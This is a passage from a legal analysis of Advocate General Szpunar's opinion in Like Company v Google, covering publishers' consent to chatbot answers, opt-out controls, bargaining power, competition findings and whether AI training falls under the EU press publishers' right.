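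The publisher's own server logs are more useful, since they record when each page was requested. A publisher could ask the chatbot about an obscure article and check whether a request for that page arrived moments later. If the server should have refused the request and didn't, the publisher has some initial evidence for a case. But a system that answers from an index may make no new request, and a crawler that hides its identity may look like an ordinary reader, so a log with no identifiable request from the chatbot doesn't prove that it didn't use the article.

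Facts that appear only in the subscribers' version can also help. If the free preview of the boathouse article leaves out the price and no other source has published it, an answer that gives €2.1 million suggests that the chatbot had the full text. The publisher would still have to rule out unauthorised copies elsewhere and show that it had not supplied the full text to a search engine itself. Distinctive wording is less helpful because a factual answer is likely to drop it.

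The provider probably has the best records of which pages the system retrieved for a question, from where and when. Under Article 6 of the EU's Enforcement Directive (2004/48), a court may order the other side to produce specified evidence once the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence sufficient to support its claims. Server logs and a series of saved answers could meet that condition, but one saved answer like the one about the dolphins probably would not.

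A later opinion by Szpunar may help publishers a little. On 19 November 2026 he advised the Court in *Streamz* (C-663/24), a case about Belgian rules on payment for online content. He thinks member states may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out any payment, according to the press release *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (CJEU, 2026). The information must be limited to what is necessary, and publishers must keep it confidential. Under such a rule, a publisher could learn how often a chatbot used its articles, but not necessarily how the chatbot reached them, because calculating a fee doesn't require that information.

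## Whether publishing openly means consent to AI answers

Like Company depends on advertising revenue, so it leaves its articles open to everyone. Google argued that publishers who do this implicitly consent to chatbots using their articles. Szpunar rejected the argument at point 227 of his opinion, largely because of how Google's crawlers work.

For open articles, consent matters only when an AI answer closely retells the text, because an answer that gives bare facts needs no permission. If Szpunar had accepted Google's argument, his test for answers would have protected hardly any free news sites, because a site that wants readers from search has to allow crawlers.

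### Google's argument and its premises

As Rijo summarises it, Google claims that freely accessible articles come with an implied licence for chatbots. The argument needs four premises:

1. The publisher has put its articles online for anyone to read, without payment or registration.
2. A publisher who objects to automated use can easily prevent it, for example with robots.txt.
3. A publisher who could have prevented it and didn't has agreed to it.
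4. The agreement covers a chatbot's answers as well as search results.

The first premise is true of balatonkornyeke.hu, and the others have some support in earlier case law. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an artist who put pictures on her website without blocking image search had consented to Google showing thumbnails of them. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the CJEU similarly explained one of its rulings on hyperlinks by saying that a journalist who lets a newspaper publish articles on an open website can be regarded as having authorised every internet user to see them.

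There is also a practical argument for Google. No search engine could ask millions of websites for permission before indexing them, and most site owners would be annoyed to be left out until they replied. Treating silence as consent and giving owners an easy way to opt out has worked fairly well for search.

Google also makes a similar-sounding argument, according to Stephenson Harwood, that Gemini's answers reach no "new public" because everyone could already read the articles online. This argument can only defeat a claim about making the articles available to the public. Copying can require permission even when anyone could read the original, so Google needs actual consent as a defence to the reproduction claim. Szpunar examines the two arguments under separate headings.

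### Why Szpunar rejected it

Point 227 undermines the second premise, that a publisher can easily say no. In the passage Schrepel reports, Szpunar notes that bots collecting pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those indexing pages for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. Blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore let Google's bots in because it wants readers to find its site. That explains the decision at least as well as agreement to AI answers does, so a court can't infer from it that the publisher agreed.

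This reasoning fits Google better than it fits a chatbot company without a dominant search engine. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers and keep its place in Google's results. If the Court relied only on the shared bots, OpenAI might be able to argue implied consent when Google could not. That would be an odd result, because both chatbots do the same thing with the same article.

*Soulier and Doke* offers a broader reason, although it is also Google's best precedent. The case concerned a French law that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The Court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only under strict conditions. The author must actually know that someone else is going to use the work and how to prohibit it. The French law failed because it didn't ensure that each author received this information.

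By that standard, Like Company consented only if it knew in the summer of 2023 that Google's chatbot would reuse its articles, and knew how to stop it. Knowing in general that crawlers visit websites would not be enough. The case that set the standard concerned authors, not press publishers, but Article 15 takes its reproduction right from the same directive, and there is no obvious reason to infer a publisher's consent more readily than a novelist's. This reasoning would also apply to every chatbot company, whether or not it runs a search engine.

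The fourth premise, that permission to index extends to AI answers, is probably the weakest. Szpunar returned to the subject in his *Streamz* opinion of 19 November. According to the Court of Justice's press release, he thinks the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers put their own publications on an online service, but that a service's reuse of something the publisher has already put online is an "autonomous act" that falls within the publisher's exclusive right. He adds that the publisher must remain able to refuse the use or allow it free of charge. Szpunar wrote both opinions within 16 days, so *Streamz* shows that he is consistent but does not provide independent support for his view.

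The Court took a similar view in *Renckhoff* (2018). A German school had posted a photograph on its website, copied from a travel site that had the photographer's permission to show it. The Court held that the school needed new permission, even though anyone could see the picture on the travel site. It distinguished the copy from a hyperlink because removing a picture from the original site also disables any link to it, whereas the school's copy stays up. A chatbot's close retelling resembles the school's copy because Gemini's earlier answers don't change if balatonkornyeke.hu corrects or deletes an article.

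The German thumbnail case also differs from this one because a thumbnail helps people find the artist's site, so it is reasonable to assume the artist wanted it. Under Szpunar's test, an answer to a query about an open article infringes only if it leaves the reader with no need for the article. Implied consent would therefore have to cover exactly the answers that deprive the publisher of the visits it hoped to gain by letting the crawler in, and few publishers would agree to that.

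At point 159, in Schrepel's summary, Szpunar describes the older bargain on which the web rested, where publishers allowed crawling in return for traffic. An American case suggests that publishers may be unable to enforce that bargain in court. Penske, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case because Penske had not shown any formal agreement to trade its content for an amount of traffic. The decision has no authority in the EU Court of Justice, and it answered a different legal question. Still, if Google owes publishers no traffic without a formal agreement, it is hard to see why publishing openly should be enough to give Google consent for AI answers.

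Google also asked the Court to weigh the publishers' right against users' freedom of expression and information, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot*. Users would lose a lot if chatbots needed each website's advance agreement to discuss its reporting, but Szpunar's distinction between facts and expression already addresses most of that concern.

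### How publishers responded

Responding to the opinion in comments carried by Reuters, the European Publishers Council (EPC), a lobby group for the heads of large European media companies, said it was important to distinguish between allowing a search engine to index an article and authorising AI answers that substitute for original reporting. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, said the distinction was particularly important because Google is a gatekeeper in search. Publishers depend on it to reach readers, but it increasingly gives those readers AI-generated answers itself. "Publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights," she said. She also said Google should not be able to use its control over access to audiences to obtain publishers' content for its AI services.

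Mills Wade and Szpunar largely agree on consent. Her distinction between indexing and answering contradicts Google's fourth premise, and her complaint about having to choose describes the same problem as point 227 of his opinion. But Szpunar only uses the shared crawlers as a reason not to infer consent and leaves them as they are, while Mills Wade wants publishers to be able to appear in search without supplying the AI services at all.

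The EPC refers to answers that substitute for original reporting. This category also covers more than Szpunar's test, because a purely factual answer can replace a short news story. If the EPC means that such answers need permission too, it is asking for a wider right than the one Szpunar describes and would have to persuade legislators to change the directive.

At the hearing in March, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges that Google used the company's articles continuously "without consent and compensation", Courthouse News reported. He said the case could determine whether publishers keep any real bargaining power when technology companies use journalism on a large scale, and that the judges were "deciding the future of quality journalism". The case concerns one Gemini answer about dolphins, but Like Company's position on consent does not depend on that answer, because the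 company's articles were equally open whatever Gemini wrote about them.

Some publishers now refuse consent explicitly. The trade magazine Press Gazette reported in June 2026 that publishers were adding "search-only" contracts to their website terms, and planned to bill AI companies for unwanted scraping and sue those that didn't pay (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*). A term like this makes implied consent very difficult to argue, since a court can hardly infer consent that the publisher has refused in writing.

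Terms that allow crawling only for search might even restrict AI answers that take only facts from an article. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that the EU's database directive does not stop a website operator from using a contract to restrict the use of unprotected data. A publisher could try to do the same with the facts in its articles. It would first have to show that a crawler's visit creates a contract, which depends on national law and is doubtful when no human at Google has read or accepted the terms. An answer that closely retells an article infringes the publisher's right even without a contract, so there the publisher needs the terms only to rebut the claim that it consented.

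### Whether Gemini's outputs are original

In a statement to Reuters, Google welcomed the opinion's remarks on training and defended Gemini. It said Gemini learns linguistic patterns "to create original outputs rather than replicating content", and that extensive controls give publishers "clear choice and the ability to opt out".

The part about linguistic patterns describes how Google trains the model. It has little to do with retrieval, because a model that has learned only general patterns can still paraphrase an article it has just received.

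Google's account to the Hungarian court also doesn't fit the claim well. According to Inside Privacy, Google argued that Gemini has no information database of its own and relies on the Google Search database to provide "modified versions of articles" when a user has supplied the original text. A modified version of an article is not obviously an original output. The account also doesn't match the dolphin question as Rijo quotes it, because the user named the website and the subject but did not paste in the article.

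Publishers let Google collect their pages for its search database so that people could find them. That may not amount to consent to the pages' use in Gemini, because publishers may never see a separate request that they could refuse.

### What publishers can opt out of

Google's claim about opting out has more substance. On 28 September 2023 it introduced Google-Extended, a name that a website can list in its robots.txt file to refuse certain AI uses. Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the page, and the entry only limits what Google may do with it afterwards, so a publisher can't check from its server logs whether Google obeys.

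According to Google's developer documentation as of 2025, the setting keeps a site's pages out of the training of future Gemini models and out of grounding in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service for developers. Google says the setting doesn't affect whether a site is included in search or how it ranks. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google treats as part of Search. Digiday's *Generative AI, not ad tech, is the new antitrust battleground for Google* reports Google's position that AI is now a core part of how Search works, so the main way to control access is to use robots.txt to manage Googlebot, the search crawler.

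The table compares the controls. Its last row describes a British requirement, whose main obligations were due to take effect in December 2026.

| Control | What it keeps from Google's AI | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode | None, according to Google |
| Blocking Googlebot | New crawling of the page for Search and the AI features that draw on it | The page largely disappears from the results |
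| Snippet limits (instructions in a page's code) | Some or all of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The usual preview text under the link shrinks or disappears |
| British opt-out | AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the fine-tuning of models including Gemini's | The page stays in the ordinary results |

Google can answer point 227 fairly well by pointing to Google-Extended. Szpunar is right that the same bots serve both functions, but a publisher no longer has to block them to stay out of Gemini. It can add two lines to robots.txt and keep its search traffic. The "ability to opt out" is therefore real for the Gemini app, at least if Google follows its own documentation.

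A publisher who never used Google-Extended has not necessarily consented. Like Company's claim covers the period from 13 June 2023, and the setting did not exist for the first three and a half months. When balatonkornyeke.hu published the dolphin article that July, it had no way to refuse Gemini alone. The setting was available after September, but Google's announcement described it as a way to decide whether a site would "help improve" Bard and Google's developer tools. A small news publisher could easily have taken that to mean training and not realised that the setting affected answers. Under the standard in *Soulier and Doke*, a publisher who doesn't know what a setting does has not consented by leaving it unused.

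Article 15 gives publishers the right to authorise or prohibit a use, so anyone who wants to use their content normally has to ask first. The EU legislature wrote an opt-out into the directive's exception for text and data mining. Treating Google-Extended as the source of consent under Article 15 would add a second opt-out that isn't in the directive, on terms that Google sets and can change.

Google had already relied on its controls in a June 2026 policy paper, which pointed to opt-outs, takedowns and paid deals for specialised content, according to *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026). Google's consistent position is that it can use the open web unless a site objects, and that payment is for specialised content. This is coherent as a business policy, but Szpunar's point is that EU law does not presume that publishers agree to it.

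### Why publishers may not use the opt-out

The controls are weakest for the products that worry the EPC most. A site that uses snippet limits to keep its text out of AI Overviews also loses the preview that persuades people to click its ordinary link. If it blocks Googlebot instead, it loses most of its search traffic. Google's "clear choice" is close here to the choice Mills Wade says publishers should not have to make.

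Britain requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews and AI Mode while it continues to index and rank them in ordinary search, according to AEI's *Google opt outs*, an analysis from an American think tank. Publishers can withhold a single page or a whole directory. The requirement has no legal force outside Britain, so a Hungarian site depends on what Google chooses to offer in the EU.

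Even a control of this kind may go largely unused. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, subscription-based and niche outlets appear most likely to experiment with opting out, because they have less to lose from a drop in search visits. Publishers that depend on advertising have much less room to experiment. The article cites People Inc., a large American publisher whose results showed a loss of 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026. Nothing suggests that an opt-out caused this loss, so the figure shows how much a publisher can lose when search changes, but not the effect of opting out. Google told Digiday that many claims about lost traffic are "highly incomplete" and that it sends websites billions of clicks a day.

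A publisher can't find out who is right without risking a loss of visits, which a site like balatonkornyeke.hu might not be able to withstand. If it opts out and its visits fall, it may not know whether AI answers had been sending it readers, whether Google now ranks it lower, or whether people read a competitor's version in the AI answer above the links. The last of these could happen even if Google followed the British rules perfectly.

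Some publishers disagree with this caution. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported a July warning that it would be a travesty if publishers didn't use the chance to opt out. She also reported that new deals with Google leave publishers unable to opt out of AI indexing. A publisher who signs such a deal has given express consent, so the debate about implied consent no longer matters for the uses the deal covers.

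Publishers who campaign for better opt-out controls might also strengthen the argument they have just defeated, that doing nothing amounts to consent. Point 227 relies on the fact that a publisher can't block Google's AI without risking its place in search. The more completely Google separates the two, the more easily it could argue that a publisher who still does nothing has agreed. The judges could prevent this by holding, as in *Soulier and Doke*, that consent requires knowledge of the particular use, so that leaving a setting unused is never enough by itself.

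### The opinion or Google's position in search

The EPC mainly objects to Google's position in search. Of its comments that Reuters reported, only the one about answers that substitute for reporting concerns the meaning of the press publishers' right. The rest concern Google's power over access to readers, and would make little sense against a chatbot company that publishers can block without losing readers.

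The European Publishers Council had already taken that complaint to the European Commission. *The AI Complaint*, its summary of the submission, alleges that Google abuses its dominance in search through AI Overviews and AI Mode. It describes a change from a service that referred readers to publishers into an "answer engine" that uses their content without effective control or fair payment. Mills Wade's comments on the opinion largely repeat this argument. That does not make them less valid, but it makes them poor evidence of how publishers judge Szpunar's legal reasoning.

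*A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Morton, 2025) lists tying search indexing to AI use and using publishers' data for additional purposes without consent or further payment as separate kinds of anticompetitive conduct. Szpunar's view of consent addresses part of the second, since Google could no longer treat an open page as permission to retell it, but it does not address the tying. A publisher can still prevent factual answers only by keeping the page away from the AI system.

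That is why the tie between search listings and AI answers matters so much to free news sites, and why winning completely on implied consent would still leave them exposed. Search Engine Land's *Google vs publishers* doubts that even penalties from the EU's competition investigation would bring back a search page made up only of links. It also notes that publishers who try to get quoted in AI answers still depend on Google's linking decisions and on users choosing to click. A ruling on Article 15 can't change either, but a regulator could at least require Google to let publishers opt out of AI answers without losing their place in search, as Britain has done.

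## Whether publishers are in a strong bargaining position

Publishers that have not consented to AI answers can try to sell their consent, and Szpunar relies on this when he argues that his interpretation of Article 15 is fair to both sides. That interpretation lets publishers block scraping and sue over answers that closely retell their articles. At point 235, as Schrepel quotes it, he concludes that this "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

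### The fair-balance argument

EU judges often check whether their interpretation of a copyright rule strikes a "fair balance" between fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, but also the freedom to conduct a business and to receive information. An interpretation that gave up one of these rights entirely to protect another would be suspect.

Szpunar first suggests at point 233 that chatbot answers may complement the press, so the law has no reason to forbid them all. At point 234 he singles out chatbots that get around access restrictions as a threat to publishers. He adds at point 235 that publishers who can withhold their articles can charge for them. At point 238 he says Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place.

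For publishers, the most important claim is that they are in a strong bargaining position. The Advocate General's test lets chatbots pass on facts, so publishers will lose some visits without being able to sue. The result can still be fair to them if they can make up the lost revenue by selling access to their content. Otherwise, they bear most of the cost of the compromise.

### How Schrepel checked the opinion

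For his critique of 16 November, Schrepel listed every point where Szpunar makes a claim about the market in his own voice, including claims about prices, revenue, licensing, bargaining, traffic, substitution, transaction costs and whether technical measures are adequate. A second coder then read all 239 points of the opinion with a broader instruction and without seeing the first list, and the two lists were reconciled.

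That produced the 34 market claims, of which 18 have no source. The sources for the other 16 are legal scholarship, two opinions by Advocates General, American court rulings, studies by the European Parliament and the EU's intellectual property office, two press reports, and blog posts by Google and Cloudflare. Google is the defendant and Cloudflare sells bot-blocking tools to websites, so neither is a neutral source on this market.

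The sources include no competition authority, although Schrepel names five that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. He adds that Szpunar does not mention Article 102, the EU treaty's ban on abusing a dominant position, or the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms.

The second reading makes it less likely that Schrepel missed or invented claims, but the total is a poor guide to how much each claim matters. Several of the 34 claims concern licences for AI training and are irrelevant to point 235. Schrepel also accepts that a claim isn't wrong just because it has no source, and he calls several of the claims standard. His critique therefore depends much more on whether point 235 is true than on the number 18.

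### What each side can do without a deal

Schrepel judges bargaining power by each side's *outside option*, an economist's term for what a party can do without a deal. A party is in a strong position if it would lose little without a deal and the other side would lose a lot. Schrepel objects that Szpunar calls publishers strong without stating either side's outside option.

According to Schrepel, the shared bots in point 227 leave the publisher with a poor option, whereas a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another.

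An example with invented figures shows how this affects the price. Suppose a local news site would earn €100,000 a year from advertising if no AI answer used its articles, with €60,000 coming from readers who arrive from Google and €40,000 from readers who come directly. AI answers reduce the search income by €10,000, leaving the site with €90,000. Google would lose only €500 a year by doing without this site, because other sites cover most of the same news.

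If the site can refuse AI answers only by blocking Google's search crawler, refusing would lose it all its search readers and leave it with €40,000. That is €50,000 less than it would earn by allowing the AI answers, so it will let Google use its articles for nothing, and Google has no reason to offer even the €500.

If the site could instead refuse AI answers and keep its place in search, it wouldn't recover the full €10,000, because Google could answer many of the same questions from rival sites. If it recovered €2,000, it would earn €92,000. It would then want at least €2,000 for its permission, but Google would pay at most €500, so the site would do better to refuse and would get no payment from Google.

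The result changes if 100 similar sites, which together produce all the region's news, refuse at the same time. Google can't replace them, so the readers return and each site earns €100,000. If Google would lose €2 million a year without them, it can pay each site up to €20,000. Each site needs at least €10,000 to agree, so both sides can gain from a deal.

| Invented case | Site's income if it agrees for free | Site's income if it refuses | Least the site would accept | Most Google would pay per site |
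|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing also removes the site from search | €90,000 | €40,000 | Nothing | €500 |
| The site can refuse AI answers alone | €90,000 | €92,000 | €2,000 | €500 |
| 100 sites refuse AI answers together | €90,000 | €100,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |

Szpunar's premise that chatbots need the press is plausible for the press as a whole, but a publisher negotiating alone has to show that Google needs its particular articles. An outlet with exclusive reporting may be able to show this, but a site that covers the same council meeting as other local outlets probably can't. Szpunar's test also weakens the publisher's position, because Google can avoid paying by having Gemini write plain, factual summaries.

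Publishers can improve their position by acting together. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes initiatives such as national bargaining organisations. These groups have to be careful because competition law restricts price agreements between competitors.

Point 235 is more convincing for a chatbot company without a large search engine. A publisher can refuse OpenAI without losing its readers from Google, and would lose few from ChatGPT. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, an August 2026 paper from an American law and economics think tank, cites research by Shi, Zhu and Gu in which only 5.2% of ChatGPT conversations led to a click on an outside link. Some large publishers have also secured paid deals. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. But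 that deal is weak evidence of what a free site about Lake Balaton could charge.

How much publishers would lose by refusing Google is uncertain. ICLE's review of the research includes evidence that blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic. It also cites Grossman and colleagues, who found that sites blocking Google's AI crawler were less likely to appear in AI Overviews. Blocking may have caused this, or the sites that block may differ from the others in some other way.

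### What competition authorities have found

Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. He names the authorities of France, Germany, Spain and Britain, and the European Commission. Their work generally supports his view of Google's power, but some went much further than others.

France provides the best evidence. When it introduced the press publishers' right, Google announced that it would display protected content only if publishers let it do so for free. In 2020 the French competition authority treated this as a potential abuse of dominance, because publishers who refused risked losing visibility in search. The Paris Court of Appeal largely agreed, according to ICLE. The court held that the right did not guarantee payment, but that Google had to negotiate seriously.

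In 2024 the French authority fined Google €250 million for breaking its commitments in that case. Part of the decision concerned Gemini, then called Bard. Google had not told publishers that the chatbot used their content, and had given them no way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared in other Google products. The authority found that this made it harder for them to negotiate payment. These facts are very close to the first case in the invented example, and they concern the product over which Like Company is suing.

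The German and Spanish cases are weaker evidence. Germany's Bundeskartellamt examined Google News Showcase, a service that pays publishers for selected news content, and closed the case in 2022 after Google changed its terms. One change was meant to ensure that joining the service didn't make it harder for publishers to enforce their press right. Spain's CNMC opened proceedings in 2023 over whether Google had imposed unfair conditions on publishers and news agencies. Opening a case shows only that an authority considers an allegation worth pursuing.

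Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt directly with AI answers when it imposed the British opt-out requirement on 3 June 2026. It also ordered Google to explain clearly how it uses publishers' search content in generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA announced that the measure would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google", which implies it thought their position was too weak before.

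Google had told the CMA that controls for individual pages were feasible but would take nine months to build, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that, on the day of the CMA's order, Google also announced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features that does not affect ordinary search rankings. So a site in Hungary no longer has to block Google's search crawler to stay out of those features.

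In December 2025, the European Commission opened its investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without adequate payment or a meaningful way to refuse, and whether its access to that content disadvantages rival AI developers. In July 2026, it asked publishers whether they planned to use the new opt-out and what would persuade them to use it, with answers due on 28 August. This questionnaire is the latest reported step, and Schrepel still called the case an investigation in mid-November.

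The conduct the Commission is investigating only partly overlaps with the conduct before the Court, although Schrepel calls it "the same conduct". The investigation mainly concerns AI answers inside Google Search, while Szpunar wrote about online chatbots. For the Gemini app, Google-Extended makes the second case in the example more realistic than the first. Stanciuc explains that a publisher might still hesitate to leave the search features because it could disappear from the part of the results page that users increasingly see first.

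Brazil's competition authority, CADE, which is not one of Schrepel's five, once took a more favourable view of Google. Its economists found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took from them, and that there was too little evidence that short extracts in search results kept readers away from publishers' sites. CADE closed the case in 2024 but reopened it in 2026, this time including AI Overviews. The earlier findings don't show that publishers can bargain, because a publisher that gets many of its readers from Google has more to lose by refusing it.

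### Whether copyright law has to deal with market power

Szpunar's defenders could reply that his job was to interpret Article 15, and that the scope of the right shouldn't depend on the defendant's market share, because it protects a publisher against a small chatbot company as well as against Google. If Google abuses its position in search, the Commission can use competition law to impose fines and order changes that a judgment on Article 15 could not.

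ICLE argued for such a division before the opinion, in a criticism of competition authorities. In its view, copyright law should decide whether AI providers may use publishers' work and on what terms, while competition law should protect rivalry between AI providers. It points out that a new chatbot company may take as many readers from publishers as Google does without being dominant in any market. Google could also offer its summaries only in a standalone Gemini service, and if it wasn't dominant among AI assistants, competition law would give publishers little help.

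This is a good answer to the complaint that Szpunar ignored Article 102. It also makes the press publishers' right more important, since that right may be the only protection publishers have against a chatbot that isn't tied to a dominant search engine. But it doesn't justify point 235, where Szpunar used a claim about bargaining strength to show that his solution was fair. He could have left market power to other authorities and said nothing about it.

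The judges can easily avoid the problem by adopting the Advocate General's legal test and leaving that sentence out, because the distinction between facts and expression doesn't depend on publishers being in a strong bargaining position. They would then have to explain the balance differently, perhaps by saying that the right protects publishers' investment without guaranteeing them an income.

*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, from the American think tank Brookings, offers some support for point 235. It argues that AI systems need a continuous supply of good human work, so AI companies harm their own products if they ruin the people who produce it. On this view, publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use. That may well be right for the industry over many years, but it doesn't help a small publisher pay its staff this month. Google also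 has little reason to support any one site if it expects others to keep publishing.

A fee imposed by law wouldn't necessarily solve this. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* considers making Google pay for the content in its AI answers, but warns that earlier attempts to mandate licence fees failed because of unequal bargaining power. Publishers might also come to depend on Google for funding, and they still wouldn't get their readers back.

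### What the Meta judgment allows governments to do

Six months before the Advocate General wrote point 235, the Court had described publishers as the weaker side in *Meta Platforms Ireland (Fair Compensation)*, decided on 12 May 2026. The case concerned an Italian law on payment for press articles used online. The law requires platforms to negotiate with publishers, to give them the data needed to calculate a payment, and not to make their articles less visible in search results during the talks. If the parties can't agree on an amount, either may ask AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, to determine it. A platform that withholds data can be fined up to 1% of its turnover.

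Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that these duties went beyond Article 15 and restricted its freedom to conduct a business. The judges accepted that the duties limit that freedom but said the limit appears justified, subject to checks by the Italian court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), only platforms have the information needed to value the use of articles, such as the revenue that use brings in. This puts publishers "in a weaker negotiating position" when the parties determine fair remuneration. The ban on reducing visibility is meant to stop platforms from pressuring publishers during the talks.

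This doesn't flatly contradict Szpunar, because a publisher could hold something a chatbot company badly needs and still not know how much to charge for it. But the judges' concern about visibility is close to Schrepel's, and the Court will find it hard to repeat point 235 without explaining how it fits with the May judgment. Szpunar's July 2025 opinion in the Meta case is also difficult to reconcile with point 235. According to *EU's Advocate General sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute*, published by the picture industry association CEPIC, he described measures to restore balance in a market with a "strong imbalance between platforms and publishers". He may think chatbots need news more than social networks do, which would explain the change for some companies, but less easily for Google.

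The judgment does not entitle every publisher to be paid. Payment has to be in return for permission to use articles, and publishers must be free to refuse permission or give it for nothing. A platform that doesn't use the articles owes nothing. The Court decided that Italy may have a compensation system that meets these conditions, and left it to the Italian court to check whether Italy's does. The European Publishers Council overstated the ruling in *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), where it said the Court had agreed that Meta should compensate publishers for snippets.

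Under these conditions, payment for chatbot answers depends on the test for infringement. Under Szpunar's test, a national regulator couldn't make Google pay for answers that take only facts from open articles. The publisher would have something to license only if Gemini closely retold the articles.

Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* identifies another gap in the Court's ruling that platforms owe nothing for articles they don't use. The Court did not address the possibility that a platform might stop displaying a publisher's articles to make the publisher accept a low price or none. The Italian rule protects visibility during negotiations but doesn't oblige the platform to reach an agreement. In the second case of the invented example, Google could supply all its data, negotiate politely and still decide that the site is worth no more than €500.

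### What Szpunar added in Streamz

The Belgian law in *Streamz* resembles the Italian one. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta, Spotify and several music companies were among those challenging it, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court whether it was compatible with EU law. Szpunar gave his opinion in the case three days after Schrepel's critique.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Advocate General accepted a duty to share information and advised that a country may have an administrative authority supervise negotiations between publishers and online services. Citing the Meta judgment, he said both sides must remain free not to make a contract. His objections to the Belgian law concerned its separate rules on payments to authors and performers, some of which could discourage licences covering several countries.

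*Streamz* makes point 235 look less like an argument against government help for publishers. Szpunar evidently sees no conflict between giving publishers an exclusive right and letting a regulator help them use it. But he was asked what EU law *permits*, so the opinion gives publishers no right to such help in countries that haven't provided it.

Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy have adopted extra bargaining measures, according to ICLE, and *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* adds Poland and France. Hungary is on neither list. Unless the Hungarian legislature introduces a similar system, Like Company would have to negotiate with Google without a regulator's help even if it won its case.

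## Whether training on news articles is permitted

Publishers can also sell their articles as training material. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts at point 122 of his opinion that a market for training licences already exists. But Szpunar reads EU law as generally allowing AI developers to train on published work without a licence, unless the owner has objected. He gives this view only "for the sake of completeness", as Cornelißen quotes him, because he thinks the Court should not answer the training questions.

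### Why the training questions are hypothetical

The Court presumes that a national court's question is relevant, but it declines to answer one that clearly has no bearing on the dispute. According to the CJEU, Szpunar puts both training questions in this category because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

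The lack of evidence in the case file is hard to dispute. Like Company's only example is Gemini's answer about dolphins, which retrieval can explain without training on the article. Like Company could reply that it can't prove more because only Google knows what data it used to train its models. That is a real difficulty for publishers, but the Court interprets EU law on the facts a national court gives it and doesn't investigate them itself. The Hungarian court could look for better evidence and refer the questions again.

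Better evidence would not help if training is legally not an "online use". Szpunar accepts that a chatbot makes online use of an article when it fetches it to answer a waiting user. Training happens on the developer's own machines, and nobody on the internet receives anything from the article during training. A crawler collected the article online, but if that were enough, almost any copy of a web page would count and the word "online" would exclude very little.

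The directive's wording gives publishers a decent counter-argument. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 expressly applies to the press publishers' right in Article 15(1), and the legislature would hardly have made an exception for automated analysis if such analysis could never fall within that right. Szpunar's position is still tenable, because some automated analysis takes place online for a customer, such as when a media-monitoring service scans articles for its clients. But the point is debatable enough that the judges might hesitate to call the questions hypothetical on this ground alone.

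If Szpunar is right about online use, the press publishers' right doesn't restrict training, even when a publisher has opted out. Rijo summarises the opinion as generally allowing training on news unless publishers opt out. That is a fair summary for copyright, but to enforce the opt-out, a publisher would have to prove that it owns the copyright in its articles, which Article 15 was supposed to make unnecessary. Like Company doesn't claim copyright, so on this view it would lose on training even if Google had copied its entire site.

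If the judges refuse to answer because evidence is missing, another press publisher can bring the same questions back with better evidence. But if they refuse because they hold that training is not an online use, they will have settled the matter for every press publisher in the EU.

### Training outside the EU

In his provisional analysis, Szpunar first considers whether EU law can protect anyone against training carried out outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a copy is made governs that copy. A developer could download the articles, prepare them and train the model without making any copies in the EU.

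Territoriality is less of a problem for retrieval than for training, because the chatbot is answering users in the EU. Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) may regulate retrieval "in accordance with the principle of territoriality". Having European users connects a chatbot's training to the EU much more weakly when the copying took place in an American data centre a year earlier.

The difference matters because American law may be more favourable to developers. Verfassungsblog noted in July 2025 that two lower American courts had already applied fair use, a flexible defence to copyright claims, to AI training. If EU law does not cover training outside the EU, developers can avoid its conditions by training there.

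EU lawmakers tried to close this gap with the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including publishers' opt-outs. Recital 106 in its preamble says this should apply wherever the training took place. But the duty is a condition for selling models in the EU, and regulators enforce it. The recital doesn't make copying in Oregon an infringement of a Hungarian copyright, so a publisher whose opt-out was ignored by a foreign developer might have good grounds to complain to the regulator but be unable to claim damages.

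### The copies made before and during training

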